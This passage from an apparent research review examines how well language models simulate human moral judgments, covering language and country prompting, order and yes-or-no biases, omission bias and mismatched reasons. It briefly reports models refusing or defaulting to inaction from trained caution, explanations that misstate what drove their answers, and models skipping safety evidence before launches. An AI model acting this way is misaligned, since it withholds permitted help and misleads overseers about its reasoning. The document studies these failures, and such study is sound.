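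In the ISSP results, naming the country reduced Llama's error somewhat but not GPT-4.1's. Both models estimated a worldwide average for each question as well as an average for each country. Going by the published figures, using the worldwide estimate for every country would have given a squared error of roughly 0.42 for GPT-4.1 and 0.40 for Llama. The estimates for named countries had errors of 0.43 and 0.34. Naming the country did raise both models' correlations with the real averages, from roughly .51 to .60 for GPT-4.1 and from .39 to .50 for Llama. The estimates therefore captured some of the differences between countries, but GPT-4.1's mistakes about individual countries cancelled out the benefit.

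### Asking in the country's language

A researcher can also ask the question in a country's language without naming the country. The idea is that a model learned Arabic, for example, mainly from text by Arabic speakers, and may also have learned their moral views.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The questions ask whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion or political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered each question ten times in every language the surveys had used. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken the survey in each language.

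The prompts named no country or population, so the model gave its own moral judgments. These changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the countries' views. The judgments matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

The errors depended on the topic:

- The model condemned cheating on taxes, dodging fares, taking bribes and wrongly claiming benefits in almost every language, more harshly than people do.
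- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed close to the range found in Western countries, while real opinion varies far more.
- It found suicide, prostitution and the death penalty more acceptable than people outside the West do.
- It was generally more accepting of political violence than people are, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs.

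The paper is inconsistent about whether the model judged abortion and the other personal matters more strictly or more permissively than people outside the West did. The finding that the model's answers fell within a narrow range is more reliable.

Some of the narrowing comes from the method, which distinguishes countries only by language. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all took the survey in Arabic, so they all get the same simulated answers. Most of Latin America shares one set of answers in Spanish. No model could reproduce the differences within either group using this method.

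Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, compared six languages. In the version they revised in 2026, 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters judged moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one dataset, UniMoral, speakers of each language had supplied the human judgments, so neither translation nor American labels can explain the results. These are the models' weighted F1 scores against the majority judgment in each language:

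| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues also translated a Chinese dataset into the other five languages. Russian scored highest on this dataset, at 0.51, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish. Chinese should have scored highest if prompting in Chinese brought out Chinese moral views.

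These scores could reflect either moral differences or poor command of a language. On a yes-or-no question with evenly divided labels, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33. The Hindi result is no better than that, so it looks more like a failure to do the task than a Western view of Indian dilemmas. A good control would be to ask factual questions about the same Hindi stories, because the moral scores aren't evidence about culture if the models can't say who did what to whom.

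Training data suggests why language alone may not be enough. Farid and colleagues searched OLMo 2 32B's public training text for phrases that also appeared in the model's answers. Among matching documents with a web address, 89% of those for Chinese answers and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in the same language as the answer. So the wording of the answers had local sources, even though the judgments often didn't match local opinion. This evidence is only suggestive, because shared phrases don't prove that a document shaped a verdict and OLMo 2 is mainly an English model.

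### Naming a country or using its language

A researcher who asks "How would the average person in Morocco answer?" is requesting a prediction, whatever the language of the prompt, while one who asks only the moral question in Arabic is requesting the model's own verdict. If that verdict matched Moroccan opinion, the match would be a by-product of training. Farid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ramezani and Xu, which found that the moral views models expressed didn't match the norms they inferred for 75 countries.

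Zewail and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They used translated questionnaires to collect new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, then prompted the models in the same languages. According to Dolan, the models still underestimated the moral concerns of people outside the West. Local-language prompts therefore didn't remove the error, though they may have changed its size in particular countries.

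To separate the two effects, a researcher would need four versions of the same question. For Morocco, they would be:

| | In English | In Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | The model's own verdict | The model's own verdict, identical for every Arabic-speaking country |
| "The average adult in Morocco" | A prediction about Moroccans | A prediction about Moroccans |

None of the studies described here fills all four cells with the same model and questions. Until one does, naming the population is the better default, because it at least tells the model whom to predict and can distinguish Morocco from Egypt. If the model handles the local language well, the researcher can also try the prompt in that language and keep whichever version comes closer to real answers on a few test questions. The wording should come from the survey's own questionnaire, since a new translation could change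 the meaning of the question.

The researcher should also compare the model with the simplest alternatives, such as the country's own answers from an earlier survey round, a neighbouring country's average, and the worldwide average. On the ISSP questions, predicting every country's average with the true worldwide average would have given a squared error of about 0.17, half of Llama's error and less than half of GPT-4.1's.

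## Biases and inconsistencies to test for

Even when a prompt names the population to simulate, the model's verdict can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first or whether the question asks about approving or opposing an act. People's answers also shift with wording, and people would rather save some victims than others. A faithful simulation should reproduce these effects at about their human size. Researchers therefore need to run the same test on people and models to find biases that the model adds, enlarges or reverses.

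### Order, labels and wording

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues, who built a collection of moral scenarios called MoralChoice, found that some models' answers depended on how they worded the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed how large such effects can be. They gave four open models 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, in the style of the Moral Machine. The original prompt described the two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2". The researchers then changed the format in ways that left the dilemma the same, and counted how often the answer changed:

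| Change to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged, so "Case 2" comes first | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Descriptions exchanged, labels left in place | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Question mark at the end of the instruction | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| "Better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving" | 11% | 36% | 14% |

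Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and no smaller model exceeded 1.3%. This measure is strict, because a single changed answer counts as a failure. The models also ran at temperature 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

Mistral's results fit a preference for a position better than a preference for a particular label, which is how Oh and Demberg interpret them. If the model preferred "Case 1", it would have switched to the other outcome when that label moved, but its answers barely changed. They mostly changed when the two descriptions swapped positions.

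To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the format, the researchers wrote easy cases in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Its accuracy was lowest, at 79%, when "(B)" came before "(A)", so an unfamiliar layout alone causes some errors. But the model understood the task, and its answers were much less stable when there was no obvious right choice.

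The stability of answers also depended on which attribute distinguished the two groups in a dilemma. For each attribute, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas in which the groups differed in that attribute alone. They compared three answers to each dilemma: one to the original prompt, one to a variant, and one to the same variant with letters as labels. Llama 3.1 70B's three answers failed to agree 16% of the time for humans against pets, 22% for larger against smaller groups, 59% for young against old, and 70% for women against men. The figure for gender is close to the 75% expected if the model had chosen at random.

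A model's preference for an answer label can also look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that the scenarios in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* were unbalanced. In the dilemmas about age, for example, about three quarters of the "Case 1" answers favoured the older group. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to prefer sparing older people by about 50 percentage points, without using any information about age. When they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no clear preference on several attributes.

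The simplest test is to present each dilemma twice, with the descriptions swapped the second time, and count how often the model chooses the same outcome. Researchers should compare that count with the count from repeating each prompt unchanged, because some verdicts change even when the prompt is identical.

### What moves a yes-or-no answer

Newer models can be fairly consistent across wordings if the researcher asks for ratings. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, with different amounts of reasoning. The models rated both courses of action in 24 equivalent formats, which varied the wording, the length of the scale and which end meant "acceptable". Subtracting one rating from the other gives a stance between −1 and 1. For a typical model and setting, the stance varied by only about 0.14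 between formats.

Yes-or-no questions gave much less consistent results. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. The inconsistency between the answers is:

d = share of "yes" to "Do you approve?" − share of "no" to "Do you oppose?"

A consistent model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". The published figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. These two numbers separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position:

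- The average, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no".
- Half the difference, −0.21, is the pull towards whichever option came last.

Answering "no" to both questions isn't always a contradiction, because someone with mixed feelings may neither approve nor oppose. But mixed feelings can't explain why the order of the two words matters.

A score near zero can also hide a bias. GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning scored −0.08 on the ordinary test. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and balanced the letters and their order, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. In the ordinary version, a bias towards the word "no" presumably cancelled this out.

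These biases are strongest where a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

Probability of choosing an action = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance, m is how strongly the format pulls the model's choice, and s is small if the model's choices follow its stance closely. The sign before m depends on whether the format favours the action. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. At a stance of 0, the model chooses the action 88% of the time in one format and 12% in the other. At a stance of 0.8, it chooses the action more than 99% of the time in both.

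A test on easy scenarios can miss a bias that would change the results on hard ones. Such a bias is most likely to change results where the model's answers are split, and those may not be the scenarios people disagree about.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking for ratings or letting the model answer in its own words. In Huang's experiment, models wrote out what they would do, and another model recorded each choice. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of these answers, and the results correlated with the models' rating-based stances at a median of .87. The two methods agree with each other, but the experiment did not test whether either comes closer to human answers.

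### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for it in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* by asking models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. The second task makes their results directly relevant to simulation.

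*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study whose first experiment compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 problems. Thirteen of the problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action would break a moral rule. Strict rule-following therefore can't explain the whole effect, since it gives no reason to avoid an action that breaks no rule.

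The other nine problems set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water in a drought. The models gave more altruistic answers than the participants did. A researcher who used them to forecast how many households would save water would probably overestimate the number.

In a second experiment, Cheung and colleagues gave 474 new participants logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and found the omission bias again. They also found that most models leaned towards answering "no", so the models' advice could reverse when the question was reversed. 404 Media reports that the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

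The researchers then adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate, and gave them to 491 people. The models showed both biases again, but according to Dolan, the participants showed neither. In the more serious dilemmas, people also showed the omission bias, though less strongly than the models.

A single question can't separate the two biases. Suppose a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. A friend in the car knows how to end its suffering. The researcher can vary both what the friend will do by default and which answer means inaction:

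| | If the driver does nothing | Question | Answer that means inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The deer keeps suffering | Should the driver tell the friend to kill the deer? | No |
| B | The deer keeps suffering | Should the driver stay silent? | Yes |
| C | The friend kills the deer | Should the driver stop the friend? | No |
| D | The friend kills the deer | Should the driver stay silent? | Yes |

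Different preferences and biases then produce different patterns of answers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the deer's suffering to end | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wants the deer to live | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefers inaction | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prefers the word "no" | No | No | No | No |

Questions A and B alone can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a wish to let the deer live, and questions A and C alone can't distinguish that preference from one for answering "no".

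The deer comes from Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, who built 218 pairs of questions like A and C from MoralChoice scenarios. They counted how often each model chose inaction both times, action both times, or the same outcome both times:

| Model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
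| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Lee and colleagues treat "inaction twice" as omission bias. But inaction always means answering "no" in their questions, so a model biased towards the word "no" would get the same score. Random answers would also produce inaction twice 25% of the time and action twice 25% of the time, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than the first column alone. That difference shows a strong lean towards inaction or "no" in Gemma 3 12B, and a lean the other way in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

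The larger model had the lower rate of double inaction in all three model families tested at two sizes. These rates describe unusually hard cases. The researchers kept a scenario only if GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to follow five ethical theories in turn, gave consistent but opposite answers under at least two of them. The average rate of double inaction was 30% on the scenarios they kept and about 12% on the rest. The researchers collected no human answers, so the table doesn't show whether any model's bias is larger than people's.

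### Where the lean towards inaction comes from

The best evidence suggests that the biases towards inaction and "no" come from post-training. In a fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning for chat. Dolan reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but the version without post-training did not, and neither did Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. Developers may have rewarded caution in general, and the model may then apply it even where inaction does more harm. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

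Newer models lean in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no", while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna leaned towards the affirmative answer. A correction that worked for one model could therefore make another worse.

Reasoning before answering often helps. With substantial reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's score on the approve-and-oppose test moved 0.70 points towards zero. Luna's pull towards the affirmative fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning setting rose, although its score on the ordinary test barely changed. Huang also found that models don't always reason when a reasoning setting is chosen. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of requests. Researchers should therefore report both the setting and the number of reasoning tokens used.

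The kind of reasoning matters too. Lee and colleagues found that, on average, models were less likely to choose inaction both times when they reasoned step by step or stated a general moral principle before answering. They were more likely to do so when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. The researchers suggest that a model may start with a cautious "no" and then produce reasons for keeping it. The step-by-step and general-principle prompts also made models more likely to choose action both times, so some of the apparent improvement only replaced one inconsistency with another.

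### Preferences that are stronger than people's

GPT-4o was not the only model to exaggerate human preferences in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. Many of the 52 models favoured the same groups as people but more strongly. The table shows how much a trait changed a group's chance of being spared, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its last column describes Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which behaved alike:

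| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Three Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | about −0.5 |

All the models in the table showed stronger preferences for humans and for women than people do, and reversed people's mild preference for fit people. GPT-4 also showed a stronger preference for pedestrians than people do, while the Claude models reversed that preference. The paper gives people's preference for women as 0.1 in most places and 0.3 in one.

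A model whose answers vary too little can exaggerate human preferences. If people save a woman over a man 55% of the time, their preference is 0.1 (55% minus 45%), but a model that always gives the majority's answer would show a preference of 1.

The order of the options may also explain some of these results. The 52-model study generated its dilemmas by the earlier method and doesn't mention balancing them. Oh and Demberg found that this method always gave pedestrians one label and passengers the other. A model that always chose the same label would therefore appear to have the strongest possible preference for one group. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by 0.7. The update may have changed the model's priorities, or only which label it tends to choose.

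This problem can't fully explain GPT-4's preference for saving humans over pets. The imbalance there was about three to one, so always giving the same answer could produce a preference of only about 0.5, while GPT-4's was above 0.9. On balanced dilemmas, GPT-4 and some other larger models still showed preferences on several attributes, although many of these differed substantially from the earlier results. The strong preference for saving humans over pets is therefore more credible than the published figures on pedestrians and passengers.

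Newer model versions weren't reliably closer to human preferences. The overall distance fell from 1.1 for Llama 2 7B to 0.8 for Llama 3 8B, then rose to 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer (a rank correlation of −.54 between size and distance). Researchers should repeat the test whenever they change models, including when a provider updates a model they already use.

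### No general lean towards utilitarian answers

Most models chose to save the larger group in the Moral Machine dilemmas, which can make them look strongly utilitarian, but they look less so in other dilemmas. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranians who spoke Persian and English had answered in earlier studies.

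Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge, while 37% of people answering in Persian and 35% of those answering in English said they would push him. When the models could push the man, pull a lever or do nothing, both chose to pull the lever. Both said they would take a hospital director's son off a ventilator to save five patients, as did 55.5% of people. The researchers conclude that the models' answers depended on the situation and did not consistently follow either utilitarianism or deontology.

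This is reasonable evidence against a simple label such as "utilitarian", but some of the scenarios don't test utilitarianism well. In one, the choice labeled utilitarian is to keep money from a lost wallet for urgent expenses. In another, it is to lie on a résumé to get a job. Both acts benefit the person who does them, and a utilitarian might well oppose them, so the models' refusals show little about how they weigh lives or welfare.

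The models also appear to have answered each question only once, so the results don't show whether a choice was stable or due to chance. In a check on newer versions, ChatGPT's choices matched on 82.4% of questions and Sonnet's on 70.6%. The paper introduces this check as a test of option order but presents the figures as a comparison of versions, so the cause of the changes is unclear.

In most of the scenarios with ratings, the models gave inaction one of the lowest available scores. For example, both rated it 1 or 2 out of 7 when the alternative was to divert oxygen from one patient to save five. This seems to conflict with the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different scenarios, and rating each option separately is a different task from choosing one or answering yes or no, so a model can rate inaction low and still answer "no" when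 asked whether to act.

Himmelreich found a similar dependence on format when he reworded his questions to OpenAI's models. Researchers who want to describe a model's moral leaning should therefore test several kinds of dilemma in more than one answer format. A single score for how utilitarian a model is will mostly reflect the scenarios and format used to produce it.

### The people in the dilemma

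Models can judge the same act differently depending on who is involved. Wentao Xu, Yuqi Zhu and Yile Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials on four dilemmas, some about protecting someone and others about harming someone. They varied protected attributes (traits such as sex or race that discrimination law covers), both one at a time and in combination. All nine models showed biases, and the open models favoured marginalized groups more strongly than the closed ones did.

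A model's preference for a marginalized group may come from post-training that discourages prejudice. If the public doesn't share that preference, it is an error in the simulation. An accurate forecast has to include the public's prejudices, even though AI systems shouldn't act on them.

To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure the same effect in people and in the model. Let h be how much people's approval of an act changes when one character changes, for example from a man to a woman, and let m be the change in the model's answers. These are invented results, in percentage points:

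| Change in people (h) | Change in the model (m) | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Copied the human bias |
| 5 | 20 | Enlarged it |
| 5 | −10 | Reversed it |
| 0 | 10 | Invented a bias |
| 5 | 0 | Missed the human bias |

The main result to report is m − h, the size of the bias in the model minus its size in humans, with a confidence interval. A small human sample can easily miss a difference of 5 points, in which case a model that reproduces the human bias accurately will seem to have a bias that people lack.

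Testing with a single prompt format is particularly risky for gender because models' answers about it are unstable. If a model favours women when the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" but not when they are labelled "(A)" and "(B)", the difference comes from the prompt, and the researcher has no stable preference to compare with people's. Changing a character's name may also suggest another age, religion or social class, and replacing "a man" with "a surgeon" changes both the person's status and how many lives that person might save. It is safer to change one word at a time and keep the rest of the story identical.

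### A test grid

A small set of prompts can test for several of these biases at once. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug left, and a man and a woman of the same age both need it. The hospital will give it to one of them unless the doctor redirects it to the other. The grid varies who will get the dose, how the question reads and which answer comes first. The last column contains invented results, with each prompt run 50 times:

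| | Dose is going to | Question | Order of answers | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The man | Should the doctor redirect it? | Yes, no | 25% |
| 2 | The man | Should the doctor redirect it? | No, yes | 35% |
| 3 | The man | Should the doctor leave things as they are? | Yes, no | 35% |
| 4 | The man | Should the doctor leave things as they are? | No, yes | 45% |
| 5 | The woman | Should the doctor redirect it? | Yes, no | 15% |
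| 6 | The woman | Should the doctor redirect it? | No, yes | 25% |
| 7 | The woman | Should the doctor leave things as they are? | Yes, no | 45% |
| 8 | The woman | Should the doctor leave things as they are? | No, yes | 55% |

A researcher who used only prompt 5 would find that the woman gets the dose 85% of the time and might report a strong bias towards women. With only prompt 1, the woman gets it 25% of the time, which looks like a strong bias towards men. Averaging over all eight prompts separates the effects, because each one balances out the others:

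| | Model | People (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "no" | 65% | 51% |
| Chooses inaction | 60% | 59% |
| Gives the dose to the woman | 55% | 55% |
| Chooses the answer listed first | 45% | 50% |

This model reproduces people's slight preference for the woman and their preference for inaction. It also adds a bias towards "no" and a smaller one towards the last answer. If the researcher can't remove these two biases by changing the format, averaging over the eight versions will still cancel most of their effect on the comparison between the man and the woman.

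The same grid works for other scenarios, with some additions:

- Repeat it with "(A)" and "(B)" in place of "yes" and "no", and let each letter stand for "yes" half the time. This can reveal a pull towards the affirmative answer that the ordinary version conceals.
- Include a paraphrase of the story, after people have confirmed that its meaning is the same.
- Exchange other characters one at a time, such as a younger and an older patient, and give each of them the dose by default equally often.
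- Ask for a rating of each option as well. If the ratings stay steady while the yes-or-no answers change, the answer format is probably at fault.
- Count refusals separately. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Llama 2 7B gave a usable answer to about 80% of the dilemmas, and the 13B version to almost none. Leaving refusals out can bias the result if a model refuses more often when a particular group is at risk.

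With 50 runs per prompt, the averages for one scenario have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. More runs make that scenario's result more precise, but they don't show whether the bias appears in other scenarios. To support a claim about moral dilemmas in general, the researcher should add scenarios rather than more runs, ideally several dozen, and calculate the uncertainty from how much the effect varies between them. Each human participant should see only one version of a scenario, because people who notice that two questions are equivalent may adjust their second answer to match the first.

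## Checking whether the reasons match as well as the verdicts

A model can pass every test for bias and still reach people's verdicts by giving weight to different things. In that case, it may go wrong as soon as the scenario changes. Suppose a neighbour who is going away asks Maya to water his plants. She promises to do it but doesn't bother, and the plants die. People and a model both rate this −2.4 on the scale from −4 to +4. A researcher then collects ratings for three variants of the story (all the numbers are invented):

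| Did she promise? | Did the plants die? | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Yes | No | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| No | Yes | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| No | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

People's ratings depend mostly on the broken promise, while the model's depend mostly on the dead plants. The original story contains both, so its ratings can't reveal this difference. A researcher who tested only stories like that one would find perfect agreement, but the model would then poorly predict how people rate a broken promise that harms nobody.

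Asking the model for its reasons looks like an easy way to find out, but a stated reason raises three separate questions:

- Does it resemble the reasons people give?
- Did it produce the verdict?
- Is it a good reason?

A model could give the same reasons people give even if none of them affected its verdict, and it could give reasons that a philosopher would admire but hardly anyone in the public would offer. A researcher simulating public opinion mainly needs reasons that resemble people's, while someone seeking moral advice needs good reasons. Anyone using a model's stated reasons to predict its next verdict needs to know whether those reasons produced its previous verdict.

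### How far the reasons overlap with people's

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared verdicts and reasons on the same items. The study used 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and left out many that a reader could answer without moral judgment. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item, and seven models did the same task under the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the items.

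When annotators judged an everyday act to be wrong, they ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. In the deontology part, they judged whether someone's excuse for not doing something was reasonable, classified the excuse, and ticked principles if they saw a moral issue. The researchers compared two annotators' ticks using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one ticks harm and respect and the other ticks harm and promises, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33.

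| Reasons compared | Two people | Person and model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Classification of the excuse (same choice) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in items about justice (same choice) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

On a single item, a model is nearly as good a guide to one annotator's reasons as another annotator is. For everyday acts, the overlap in reasons is 0.350 between a person and a model and 0.420 between two people, so the model figure is 83% of the human one. For excuses, it is 89%. The model figures pool all seven models, including four smaller open ones.

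The leading models' reasons overlap far more than people's do. Respondents simulated with these models would therefore agree too much about why an act is wrong, just as repeated sampling makes verdicts too uniform.

The difference is clearer in totals over many items, because chance variation between annotators averages out. People most often classified an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), while the leading models most often classified it as morally wrong (57.0%). In one item, someone who should pay at a toll booth gives the excuse that he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people classified it as irrelevant, while every model classified it as morally wrong.

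Both descriptions fit a stolen car, so part of this gap may come from how the annotators understood the categories. There were only five annotators, all from Central Europe, so a shared habit in filling in the form could shift the totals. The gap on promises is harder to explain this way. For excuses, people chose keeping promises more often than any other principle, at 26.9% of their choices. The models chose it much less often, and chose harm, respect and justice more often.

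The models were giving their own reasons here. A prompt that asked which principles the annotators would choose might bring them closer.

In a sample of thousands of people instead of five, human reasons look much more varied than the models'. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 51,776 human judgments of 1,618 quarrels from Reddit, each with a short explanation, and had ten models judge the same quarrels as often as people had. They used a classifier to find the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted these values into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

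People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, so the models mostly left out the rarer ones. The gap in values was widest for disputes that divided people, where the models' verdicts also matched people's least. Russo and colleagues report that adding sets of values drawn from human comments on the same topic to the prompts improved the models' alignment with people by 64.3%, but a researcher needs those comments first.

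Models also tend to give more high-minded reasons than people do. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used language models to sort more than 600 answers from 13 models by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for typical adults. The size of the gap is uncertain because language models did the sorting and the human figures are general norms rather than answers to the same dilemmas.

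Kasat and colleagues also report that some models give high-stage reasons for lower-stage choices, and consider this a failure of logic. That interpretation is doubtful, because Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, a person at any stage can argue for or against stealing a drug to save a dying wife.

### What people and models think of a whistleblower's motives

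Wu and Dreher asked only for ratings, which avoided the problem of comparing written explanations. In their story, Dr Bauer learns that another physician is billing a health insurer for services never provided, and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Two groups of people (125 and 742) and five models rated Dr Bauer's character from 1 to 6. They also rated how far Dr Bauer acted from duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, or hostility, meaning a wish to harm or humiliate others.

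The models ranked Dr Bauer's character across the four decisions much as people did, with reports to the hospital or the authorities at the top. The next table shows how average ratings changed from silence to any kind of report, using the version of the story given to the smaller group:

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
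| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Helping | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

Reporting the fraud did not make people think Dr Bauer was more motivated to help others, but it raised every model's rating of that motive by 0.65 to 3.52 points. It also made people suspect more hostility, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or fell.

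The contrast is sharpest when the physician goes to a newspaper. People in the larger group rated this physician's hostility 3.74, while the models' averages ranged from 1.40 to 2.21. People also rated the physician's character only slightly higher than that of one who stayed silent (2.83 against 2.64), while the models rated it 0.52 to 2.25 points higher. A researcher who checked only the ranking would greatly overestimate how much people admire leaks to the press.

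Wu and Dreher also tested whether respondents who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer rated Dr Bauer's character lower, holding the decision constant. Among people, each extra point of hostility was associated with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. Among the models, the change ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

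This result is less secure than the difference in average motives, because many of the models' ratings were at the ends of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the top rating to all three duty items. Most of the models' hostility averages were close to the bottom. When nearly every respondent gives the same rating, there is little variation from which to estimate a link. Gemini's duty ratings didn't vary at all for reports to the hospital or the authorities. When the researchers left out those two conditions, its difference from people on hostility went from nearly significant (p = .051) to far from significant (p = .714). GPT-4o's difference was significant in only 59% of random subsamples as small as the human groups.

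The respondents also rated motives and character together, so the link doesn't show that anyone first inferred a motive and then judged the character. And the experiment used only one story.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The reasons a model writes can influence its verdict only if they come first, and even then they may leave out what mattered most. Checking explanations for contradictions, as Ding and colleagues did with the trolley cases, doesn't show whether the stated reasons led to the verdict, since a consistent explanation can also be a rationalization.

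Kasat and colleagues cite two influential findings that models' step-by-step explanations can systematically misstate what drove their answers. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023, and Chen and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 in two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

A direct test is to change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to look at safety evidence before launching a system in a field such as healthcare, and explain the decision. In selected cases where the models had skipped the evidence, removing the cost of looking reversed 91% to 100% of the decisions. Raising the stated chance of a problem to 70% reversed only 9% for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 66% for Claude Opus 4.8.

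Yet the explanations often cited that probability. How the prompt presented the evidence could change close decisions, but the explanations mostly didn't mention the presentation. Tafveez chose cases where an edit seemed likely to change the decision, so these rates show what can change a decision but not how often it does. The decisions were also about business and safety rather than ordinary moral dilemmas.

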